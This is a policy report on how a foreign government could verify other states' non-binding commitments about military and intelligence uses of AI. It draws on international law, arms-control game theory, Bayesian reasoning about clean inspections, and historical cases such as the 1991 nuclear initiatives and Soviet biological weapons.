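# Verifying a foreign state's unilateral commitments on military and intelligence use of AI

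## What have states promised, and what would checking it mean?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intercepted messages, propose targets and guide weapons. A number of governments have set limits on these uses. Almost all of the limits are unilateral commitments, which are promises a state makes about its own conduct without a treaty that gives others the right to check it. Binding law mostly does not cover these uses. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The limits appear instead in declarations, internal directives, presidential orders and spoken statements. A foreign government that wants to know whether another state keeps such a promise has to begin with the wording, because much of it forbids less than is commonly believed.

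### What the promises contain

The most widely endorsed promise is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The US State Department published it in February 2023 at an international summit in The Hague and described it as "non-legally binding guidelines" (MeriTalk, *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI*). *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called it a unilateral statement and warned that it could "die on the vine" unless the United States won allies for it. By that November, 47 states had endorsed it (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*). By the first plenary meeting in March 2024 there were 54, and the endorsers planned working groups chaired by Austria,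 Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States (Akin Gump, 2024, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*). China and Russia were not on the November 2023 list, and neither were Israel and Ukraine, both then at war (DailyAI, *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI*).

Endorsers of the Declaration agree that they should take ten measures, including reviewing weapons for legality, putting senior officials in charge of high-consequence uses, testing systems throughout their life and keeping the ability to switch off one that misbehaves. The text bans no weapon or use. According to the copy in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, endorsers also recognise that the words AI and autonomy are "subject to a range of interpretations". The February 2023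 version said that states should keep human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, but the State Department left this out of the November version, which most endorsers joined. Nobody broke a promise by removing it, but anyone who cites the Declaration as a pledge on nuclear weapons is citing the superseded version.

US Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), is an instruction from the Pentagon to its own staff, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It does not require a human to be "in the loop" whenever a weapon fires, though people often describe it that way. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and sets out how to get one approved. Designers must leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels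 of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three (two of them the same) must approve it again before anyone fields it.

Weapons exempt from that review include those that engage only targets an operator has selected, supervised systems that defend a base, ship or vehicle by firing at incoming objects, and weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or mines, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need".

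It is unclear which version of the directive now governs. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that this is the first time the directive has had a fixed revision cycle. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask what would mitigate the risks of a revision that speeds up fielding, compresses testing or curtails commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgement (Gallego 2026). The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and the deadline passed on 3 September.

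Limits on intelligence work are rarer. The main American one is Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed on 7 October 2022. It governs signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals. Agencies may collect only for objectives the order lists, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate to an intelligence priority. They may not collect to suppress dissent, to disadvantage people for their race or religion, or to give American companies a commercial advantage. Unusually, the order covers people of any nationality. It also lets citizens of designated countries file complaints, and European officials question their American counterparts about the order in scheduled joint reviews. The order does not single out AI, so its limits apply whatever software agencies use. However, the president may add to the list of permitted objectives and keep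 the addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security, so people outside the US government cannot know from the published order that the list is complete.

NSPM-11 left that order alone, but its own promise on surveillance is much weaker. It bars national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which the law already bans, and its language on privacy refers to "American citizens". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to civil liberties. It may offer foreigners even less, since the protections it names do not cover them.

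Leaders also make promises in person. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xi and Biden had reached a narrower understanding on nuclear weapons in 2024.

China has made promises of its own since well before that. In April 2018, at the Geneva talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, its delegation supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but specified that the ban would not cover developing them. The paper it submitted defined such a weapon by five features, including that nobody can stop it once it starts, that it kills indiscriminately, and that it can learn to exceed its makers' expectations. Few generals would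 want such a weapon, so a state gives up little by promising not to use it. China's December 2021 position paper asked states more broadly to keep weapon systems under human control. On intelligence, its Global Data Security Initiative of September 2020 called on all states to oppose mass surveillance of one another, but set no limit specific to Chinese agencies.

European governments have set out limits on military AI in policy papers and speeches. In April 2019 Florence Parly, then the French defence minister, declared that France refused to leave life-or-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and beyond human control. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee elaborated on this position, rejecting fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepting partially autonomous ones that stay under a commander's authority. Britain's defence ministry promised in June 2022 to maintain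 human political control of its nuclear weapons however it used AI in strategic systems. For other weapons it asked only for "context-appropriate" human involvement, a standard it has declined to define in advance.

| Promise | Made by | What it rules out | Whom it protects | Who can end it | Standing in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | United States, then other endorsers | Nothing outright; urges ten practices | No one by name | Each endorser, for itself | Political text, never legally binding |
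| Directive 3000.09 (2012, reissued 2023) | US Defense Department | Fielding certain autonomous weapons without senior approval | Indirectly, civilians and friendly forces | The department or the president | Update due by 3 September; still pending in July |
| Executive Order 14086 (2022) | President Biden | Signals intelligence outside approved objectives | People of any nationality | Any president | No expiry date; NSPM-11 did not rescind it |
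| Shenzhen statement (2026) | Trump and Xi | Major military operations with no human involved | No one by name | Either leader | Political statement |
| Geneva position (2018) | China | Use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, narrowly defined | No one by name | Chinese government | Negotiating position |
| Parly speech (2019) | France | Leaving a lethal decision to a fully autonomous machine | No one by name | French government | Policy statement |
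| Defence AI policy (2022) | United Kingdom | Loss of human political control over nuclear weapons | No one by name | British government | Policy statement |

### When a one-sided promise binds

None of these is a treaty, but they could still be legally binding, because international law allows a state to bind itself through its own statements. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's pair of judgments of 20 December 1974 in the *Nuclear Tests* cases. France had been testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere above the South Pacific, and Australia and New Zealand had sued to make it stop. While the cases were pending, the French president, his office and his ministers announced in a communiqué, at press conferences and before the UN General Assembly that the 1974 series would be the last in the atmosphere. The Court held by nine votes to six that these statements bound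 France and that, since the applicants had got what they wanted, there was nothing left to decide.

A public declaration becomes an obligation when the state that makes it means to be bound, and a court infers that intention from the words and the circumstances. Nobody has to accept the promise, answer it or give anything in return, and a spoken promise counts as much as a written one. The obligation rests on good faith, because other states are entitled to rely on what a government has told the world. But the Court added that judges should read a declaration restrictively when it limits the state's own freedom of action.

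In later cases the Court was more cautious about treating a state's statements as binding. In 1986 a chamber of the Court refused to treat a remark by Mali's president, made in an interview about a border dispute with Burkina Faso, as an undertaking. Mali and Burkina Faso could have signed an agreement but had not, whereas France in 1974 had been addressing the whole world and had no other practical way to commit itself. In 2006 the full Court found that a Rwandan minister's assurance to a UN body, that her country would soon withdraw its reservations to human rights treaties, was too general and gave no time frame. The same year the UN's International Law Commission summed up the practice in guiding principles, under which a binding declaration needs clear and specific terms and a speaker with authority, normally a head of state, head of government or foreign minister, and the state may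 not revoke it arbitrarily.

Most promises about AI fail this test by design. The State Department labelled the Declaration non-binding and worded it with "should". The Pentagon addressed Directive 3000.09 to its own commands, not to any foreign government. NSPM-11 ends with a clause denying that it creates any right "enforceable at law or in equity by any party" against the United States. Executive Order 14086 has a similar clause, with an exception for its complaints procedure. The Shenzhen statement comes closest to the French pattern, because two heads of state with full authority stand behind it. But it probably does not bind either side. The two governments could have signed an agreement when they met, which is the point that defeated the claim about Mali, and a court would find it hard to say what "major" excludes.

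Governments have reasons to keep these commitments non-binding. Military technology changes quickly, and a binding promise about it would give rivals a legal claim. Governments also want to leave their successors free to choose differently, which happened quickly in the United States. Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. A framework issued with it barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from steps critical to a president's decision to launch or stop a nuclear strike. About nineteen months later, a single sentence in NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance." That appears to include the framework, and no foreign government had standing to object.

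Whether loose wording is a defect is disputed, and CNAS publications support both sides. Its 2023 commentary counted the Declaration's breadth as a strength, because many countries could easily agree to it. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study of historical attempts to restrain weapons, found that success depends on clear lines between what is permitted and what is not, and that ambiguous agreements risk a slide to widespread use. Breadth helps a norm spread, but it mostly hinders a state trying to check whether another has kept its word, since there may be no conduct that clearly counts as a breach.

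### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

A legally binding promise may still be impossible to check. In 1974 the Court declined to consider the possibility that France would not comply, saying only that an applicant could return if the basis of the judgment were affected. New Zealand did so in 1995, after President Jacques Chirac announced a new series of underground tests. What followed shows why checking involves three separate tasks.

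Monitoring is the collection of evidence. It was easy in this case because France had announced the tests and seismometers would record each one. Verification is judging from the evidence whether the state is complying. At this step, the Court dismissed New Zealand's request because the 1974 judgment had concerned atmospheric tests and these were underground. Enforcement is the response to a breach, such as a protest, a sanction, a suspension of cooperation or a return to court. Since no breach of the 1974 undertaking had been found, the legal route ended there, regardless of what Pacific governments thought of the tests.

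In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way at the Pentagon. It surveyed one official from each, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but the GAO monitored them with access that no foreign state has.

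The judgement is harder because the tenets date from a 2021 memo, which Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, distinguished from a department instruction. A team that departs from them has ignored advice rather than broken a rule, so the GAO responded mildly, with two recommendations on staffing and on the responsibilities of the office in charge.

Outsiders know little about how the Pentagon applies Directive 3000.09. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that when reporters asked, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of "any particular weapon system". Nearly three years later, the outlet's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming". So a foreign ministry does not know how many autonomous weapons have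 gone through senior review, or whether any has received a waiver.

Even a leaked document may not show whether a state is keeping its commitments. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it; the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg News obtained the new edition, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A chapter on the future envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. Asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, since the chapter is about the future and the official was describing the present. Neither shows a breach of Directive 3000.09, which has never required a human in the loop.

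The directive also uses the word "verification," but there it means engineers testing whether a weapon works as designed and senior officials confirming that it meets the directive's own conditions, with no outsiders involved. In arms control, and in the rest of this report, verification means establishing whether a state keeps its promise.

### Promises about objects and promises about uses

How to check a promise depends largely on whether it covers a weapon or a use of AI. A state may promise not to build, hold or deploy a certain weapon. It may also promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as mass surveillance or attacks that no human has decided on, but this kind of promise leaves it free to own everything it would need to break it.

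The ban on permanently blinding lasers applies to a physical object. It covers lasers specifically designed to blind permanently, but not "dazzlers", which blind temporarily. CNAS's 2022 study credits part of the ban's success to this narrow scope. A weapon has to be designed, tested, manufactured and stored, which gives observers several chances to find it, and it still exists between one check and the next. Verification can still be difficult. States can develop chemical and nuclear weapons in secret, so agreements on them may need formal inspections.

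Rules of the 1930s required submarine crews to bring a merchant ship's people to safety before sinking it. Inspecting a submarine in port would not have shown whether its crew obeyed, because compliance did not change the vessel. CNAS counts submarine warfare among the failures of arms control, mainly because commanders found the limits impractical in war. Breaches left evidence such as survivors, wrecks and distress calls, while breaches of many promises about AI would leave less.

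Under Directive 3000.09, the rules that apply to a weapon can depend on how its operators intend to use it. A homing missile that finds its own target after launch counts as semi-autonomous only if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only their chosen targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. The exemption for supervised defensive guns similarly covers firing at incoming missiles but not at people. An inspector who took either weapon apart could learn what it was capable of, but would also need the unit's orders and training to know which rules applied.

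This is harder because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes, there is no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Governments have since agreed on the basic elements of one at Geneva in September 2026, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026). The same article describes a case that shows how much physical evidence can establish. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Investigators recovered an Nvidia computer from the wreckage, along with software that appeared to use visual recognition. They concluded that operators had steered the drone towards the station and that the software had then picked the specific target, probably propane tanks. This is about as good as outside evidence gets, and it required a wreck that Russia did not control. It is strong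 evidence of what the drone could do, but investigators can only infer that no operator confirmed the target in the last seconds, because the explosion would have looked the same either way.

Promises about use are usually harder to check than promises about possession, but not always. When France promised to end atmospheric nuclear tests, it kept its bombs, but stations thousands of kilometres away could have detected the fallout from a breach. Checking works when keeping a promise looks different from the outside than breaking it. For a promise to keep strikes under human control, the difference may be a few seconds of one officer's attention, and any record of it would be in logs that belong to the state under suspicion.

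Promises about surveillance are even harder to check. People whose messages an agency intercepts usually never learn of it. The cables, antennas and data centres are the same whether the agency follows a hundred suspects or stores a whole country's traffic, and under Executive Order 14086 the legality of a search depends on its purpose and proportionality, which no sensor can detect. A foreign state would also have to establish that none of the searches an agency ran in a year broke the rule. One leaked document can show a violation, but confirming compliance requires access to the agency's records, which the agency controls.

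## Why is a one-sided promise harder to check than a treaty?

When rivals have let each other check compliance, they have usually done so under a treaty. The most extensive checks were in the agreements that limited American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear forces, which contain several provisions that the promises on AI lack.

### What a treaty supplies

Treaty negotiators have to agree on what they are limiting. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres and named the existing types, so neither side could later redefine the category alone. A state that makes a one-sided promise writes and interprets the definitions itself. If Washington and Beijing disagree about which operations count as "major" under the Shenzhen statement, each can apply its own reading and sincerely report that it has complied.

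Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that under several nuclear treaties, each side reported the number, types and locations of the weapons the treaty limited, and the other checked the report with satellites and on-site measurements. Such declarations make cheating easier to prove, because a missile at an undeclared base is a breach whatever its owner intends to do with it. No government is known to have given another a comparable list of its autonomous weapons, or of the intelligence databases it searches with AI.

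Treaties can also give inspectors physical access. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors made routine visits and short-notice visits to suspect activities. At certain facilities they kept a round-the-clock presence and could examine every vehicle large enough to carry a treaty-limited item, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The Chemical Weapons Convention formally goes further by letting any member request a "challenge inspection" of another at as little as 12 hours' notice, which the target cannot refuse. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

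When the parties to a treaty inspect each other, each has something to lose by shutting the other out. A state that makes a promise alone lacks this incentive to admit inspectors, so its restraint is more fragile. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) cites a study of 48 wars between states by the political scientist James Morrow. He found that one side's violations of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other, and concluded that "Unilateral restraint is rare."

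Leaving a treaty also takes time. The INF Treaty required six months' notice and a statement of reasons, and the United States followed that procedure when it left in 2019. Notice gives a rival time to prepare. By contrast, the United States ended its limit on AI in nuclear launch decisions with one sentence in a new memorandum.

These advantages come from a treaty's verification provisions, such as inspections and data exchanges, and legal force by itself adds little. Lamberth and Scharre judge that an agreement's legal status has had little effect on whether it succeeds. Some treaties contain no inspections, and others lose them. Russia halted inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, though Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the numerical limits. The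 treaty expired in February 2026. Russia had by then offered to respect its ceilings for another year, which turned a treaty obligation into a unilateral promise. Without inspections and data exchanges to provide a number, Dmitry Stefanovich, a contributor to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, could write only that as of March Russia still appeared to observe the ceilings "to some extent".

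A treaty does not guarantee that anyone will act on a breach. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is typically slow to confront violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. This criticism of how governments enforce treaties applies at least as strongly to promises that have no agreed standard of compliance.

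### The price of being checked

A state that means to keep its promise often still refuses inspection, because inspectors can learn more than whether it is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use this problem to explain why rivals seldom agree to limit arms, even though arming is expensive and they would often be better off doing less of it. Mutual distrust cannot fully explain this, because a state can let the other side see its arming, and with enough access neither side has to rely on trust. But inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it, and how weak the rest of the state's forces are.

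Coe and Vaynman put this into a formal model. One state can arm secretly, while the other can respond with a costly step such as war or an arms build-up of its own. Cheating does not pay when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here k is the cost of a secret programme in one period, λ is the chance that it succeeds in that period, and G is the gain from success. S is the largest reward the other state could offer for honesty, and so the most it could threaten to withdraw. τ is the chance that monitoring catches a programme that has not yet succeeded, and δ, a number below one, discounts later payoffs. The cheating state loses the reward if the programme succeeds, since success reveals it, or if the programme fails and monitoring catches it.

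The inequality sets a minimum for τ. The faster cheating would work and the more it would gain, the better the monitoring has to be. A separate condition sets a maximum, above which the monitoring state would learn so much that it would do better to attack or arm than to keep the agreement. If the minimum is below the maximum, some inspection arrangement will satisfy both states; otherwise none will. If satellites and spies can provide the minimum, the states can agree without inspections.

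Monitoring matters more for promises about AI than it does in Coe and Vaynman's model. They assume that a successful programme becomes known at once, because a newly armed state gains bargaining power by showing what it has. A state that quietly removed human approval from its strikes would have no reason to reveal it. The bracket in the inequality then shrinks to τ, and deterrence depends entirely on the chance of detection.

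Coe and Vaynman see their trade-off in three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The sites it guarded most closely included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons work and protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The US government took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

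Between the world wars, the great powers could limit large warships without inspections because a battleship took years to build in an open yard. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies, because checking those limits would have required inspectors. In the first INF talks (1980–83), the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept its own proposal. The final treaty relied on narrower checks, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect a banned type of missile without revealing the design of other types.

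This evidence is good on the form agreements take but weaker on why talks fail. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That share measures how much was at stake, but the trade-off need not explain all of that arming. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of INF talks and changed much else in Soviet policy. Coe and Vaynman's claim that fuller inspections would have averted the 2003 Iraq war is plausible but untestable.

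Evidence that a state is keeping its commitments on AI often contains information the state wants to keep secret. A log proving that an officer approved a strike would also reveal how fast the unit makes decisions and what its sensors can detect. A record proving that an agency searched lawfully would name the people it watches. Inspectors can count missiles without seeing their blueprints, but it is harder for them to review the reason for choosing a surveillance target without learning who the target is.

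### Does the trade-off hold between allies?

Under the model, allies should tolerate far more inspection because they do not usually plan to attack each other. The British experience supports this only in part. Britain guaranteed France's security against Germany under the 1925 Locarno Treaty, and France later insisted that any agreement to limit air and land forces include inspections. Britain refused. The Admiralty had warned in 1932 that stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. At a ministerial meeting in June 1933, the objection was that inspection would show France that the British guarantee was "of no use at all".

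British ministers feared that France would stop relying on Britain, not that it would attack. They also had to consider an adversary, because a general inspection scheme would have exposed the same weakness to Germany. So the trade-off still exists between allies, but the inspected state risks damage to its reputation and bargaining position, and a secret reaching a third country.

Allies also have other ways of learning about each other. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to reach agreements with one another more easily, because a free press and civilian ownership make them easier to watch without inspections. Allied forces also train together and often buy the same equipment, so an allied officer may know how a weapon works in practice before any formal check. Surveillance is an exception because the ally asking for evidence may be among the targets, as Germany learned in 2013 from reports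 that the US National Security Agency had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. In that case, opening the records would reveal the operation to the government it targeted.

### What a clean check proves

When a state does allow a check and the check finds nothing, the state may be honest, or the check may have been unable to detect its cheating. The result should reassure others only to the extent that the check was likely to catch cheating.

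Suppose a government starts with a 20% belief that another state is breaking its promise. Out of 1,000 such situations, 200 involve cheating. A check that catches cheating 30% of the time exposes 60 cheaters and misses 140. If it never accuses an honest state, as Coe and Vaynman assume in their model, all 800 honest states pass. Of the 940 clean results, 140 belong to cheaters, so the belief falls only to about 15%. A check that catches 90% misses 20 cheaters, and the belief falls to about 2%. In general, if p is the starting belief and d is the chance of detection, the belief after a clean check is p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

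Repeated checks help only if each has a fresh chance of finding something. If a state is cheating, five independent checks that each have a 30% chance of detecting it would all miss it about 17% of the time. Finding nothing in all five would therefore lower the estimated probability of cheating to about 4%. If the host shows the same prepared rooms or the same selected files on every visit, the last four visits add nothing and the estimate stays near 15%.

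| Checks, all clean | Starting belief 5% | Starting belief 20% | Starting belief 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check that catches 30% of cheating | 4% | 15% | 41% |
| One check that catches 90% | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |
| Five independent checks at 30% | 0.9% | 4% | 14% |
| Five checks at 30% of the same prepared material | 4% | 15% | 41% |

How much a check reassures a state depends on how likely that state already thought cheating was. An ally that put the chance at 5% may be satisfied by one weak check, while a rival that put it at 50% will still think cheating fairly likely after the same result. False alarms make a check even less useful. Suppose a check catches 30% of cheats but also wrongly accuses 10% of honest states. Among 1,000 states, 200 of them cheating, it would flag 60 cheats and 80 honest states, so most of its accusations would be false. A clean result would lower the estimated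 chance of cheating only from 20% to about 16%.

Nuclear inspectors have faced the problem of prepared material. For decades the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on facilities that governments had declared. According to Baker, that system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, and Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections. More visits to the declared sites would not have helped much, because the undeclared work was elsewhere. Governments later strengthened the system to give inspectors wider access. Baker finds no known major failure in its strongest form, but he counts at most a few attempts at serious violation that could have tested it.

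No calculation can settle how low the final figure has to be. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected how much doubt a government would accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that would have needed inspectors.

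### Nuclear cuts without inspectors, 1991–92

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were the largest set of unverified arms control promises. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on television that, whether or not Moscow followed, the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev answered on 5 October with similar cuts, including the elimination of nuclear artillery shells, and Bush and Boris Yeltsin each announced further measures in January 1992.

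A failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 had raised fears about who controlled the Soviet arsenal, and Bush did not want to wait for a treaty. START I had taken about a decade to negotiate. The unilateral pledges he and Gorbachev made instead were quicker but less precise. Neither president published a baseline, and Bidgood and Revill list pledges to destroy "many" American naval weapons and "some" Soviet ones, with the rest going into central storage. Satellites could watch ports and storage sites, but they could not count small warheads inside a bunker.

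Outsiders learned more about the American side because the United States later published its records. Koch, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, reports that the American stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994, the fastest large reduction in its history, though other decisions contributed. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, report that Pentagon civilians insisted on keeping a significant portion of the warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage, where they stayed until the United States declared them redundant in a 2010 review. Bush's promise allowed this, so the United States could keep its word and still be able to put those weapons back on its ships.

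Russia has never published a comparable account. In 2004 a senior State Department official said Moscow had not entirely fulfilled its commitments, and the Russian foreign ministry replied that it had made a gesture of goodwill and taken on no obligations. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, calls the initiatives non-verifiable and estimates that they took "perhaps 17,000" tactical weapons out of service, the deepest cut to date. The two governments almost certainly removed thousands of weapons, but more than thirty years later nobody outside Russia can say how much of its pledge it carried out.

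### Soviet biological weapons after 1972

A treaty without inspection rights can be as hard to check as a unilateral promise. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents except in types and quantities justified by peaceful or protective purposes. A member could complain to the UN Security Council, but nobody had a right to inspect.

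The purpose test made outside observation hard, because defensive and offensive laboratories may use the same organisms and equipment. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control. Daley draws on its comparison to explain why a missile silo is far easier to identify than a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent.

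Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation that hid a very large weapons programme. The clearest outward sign came in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but some Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible, and there was not enough evidence available abroad to settle the matter.

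Insiders eventually exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work in detail. Yeltsin acknowledged the military cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak in 1992. Wasil and colleagues say the convention failed to detect the violation because it lacked verification and relied on states' reports about themselves.

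Russia, Britain and the United States tried to fix this with the Trilateral Statement of September 1992. Russia said it had ended the offensive programme, and the three agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, and later to military facilities. British and American teams went to several former Biopreparat sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russians visited sites in the other two countries, including American pharmaceutical plants, to the industry's annoyance. The teams never reached the Russian military laboratories, where the trade-off was severe, and the process had stalled by the mid-1990s. Since 2021 the State Department has assessed that Russia maintains an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

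Even a state that kept its promise could not prove it. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons and confined American work to defence. The military destroyed its stocks, although a Senate inquiry showed in 1975 that the CIA had kept a few grams of shellfish toxin against orders. The United States had largely kept its promise, but many Soviet officials, the people it most needed to persuade, did not believe the renunciation. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he thought the Americans were lying until he toured the disused facilities in December 1991, 22 years after Nixon's announcement.

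### The anti-satellite pledge

In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly up from the Earth's surface to strike a satellite. Five months earlier Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites in such a test, leaving more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris in orbit. The pledge has no inspections, declarations or agreed procedure for ending it, but outsiders can check it much more easily than the 1991 promises.

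Infrared satellites can detect the launch of an anti-satellite missile, and radars and telescopes in many countries can track the debris from a destructive test, in some cases for years. Commercial companies also sell tracking data, so a government without a space programme can check for tests too. If outsiders would notice 99% of destructive tests, a year with no debris detected lowers a 20% suspicion that a state tested that year to about 0.25%. No tracker is known to have reported a destructive American test since the United States pledged not to conduct them.

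The pledge can be checked partly because it is narrow. The United States can still keep the missiles, test them against an empty point in space and fire them in a war. But the pledge covers only tests, and it may be unclear whether a shot was one. In 2008 the US Navy shot down a failing American satellite, saying its fuel might endanger people on the ground. If something similar happened now, trackers would see the debris, but governments could still argue about whether the pledge had been broken.

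More than thirty other states have made the same commitment, and in December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to do so, with 155 votes in favour. Sarah Erickson, another contributor to the Bidgood and Revill study, proposes regular reporting and voluntary information exchanges to make the pledge more durable. Those steps would mostly help other states judge intentions, since they can already observe conduct in the sky.

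### What unverified promises can still do

Defenders of unilateral promises reply that checking is only one measure of their worth. The 1991 initiatives removed thousands of weapons while the Soviet Union was breaking up, when a verified agreement might have come too late. Nixon's renunciation gave momentum to the weak convention that followed three years later. Lamberth and Scharre note that informal agreements have succeeded before. In a note on India and Pakistan in the Bidgood and Revill study, Rabia Akhtar argues that unilateral steps can buy time and signal that a state does not intend to escalate, even when they never lead to a negotiated agreement.

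One-sided promises can also open the way to checks. In July 1985 Gorbachev announced a halt to Soviet nuclear tests. Foreign seismologists could confirm that the tests had stopped, but not whether Moscow had sacrificed anything by stopping them. President Ronald Reagan dismissed the halt, telling reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests". The moratorium nevertheless helped to revive talks on testing. In 1988 the two countries carried out a Joint Verification Experiment, which led to the ratification of two long-delayed test treaties in 1990.

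I find this reply persuasive for promises that a state has its own reasons to keep.

In 1991 the US Navy was already interested in removing nuclear cruise missiles from its surface ships, and Soviet planners expected the cuts to save about 11 billion roubles. Biological weapons were the opposite case, because the Soviet military wanted them and a secret programme was easy to hide. Armed forces now want AI for targeting and intelligence agencies want it for searching data, so promises about AI are closer to the biological case. Bidgood and Revill also caution that their three historical examples are too few to support general conclusions.

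A state can volunteer evidence to convince others that it is keeping its promise, which Bidgood and Revill call "demonstrative verification". They advise governments to choose measures that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, and to show publicly that they have carried them out even if nobody reciprocates. Cutting up a missile launcher in front of cameras meets that standard, but showing visitors a control screen with a human approval button does not, because the host chose what to show and an engineer could remove the button the next day.

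Asking a state to clarify a promise is easier than inspecting whether it complies. In the same study, Tong Zhao urges governments to stop dismissing China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first and to ask Beijing about the points on which the promise's credibility depends. Governments could ask similar questions about the Shenzhen statement, starting with what counts as a major operation and when a human has to be involved.

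## What is a written assurance worth?

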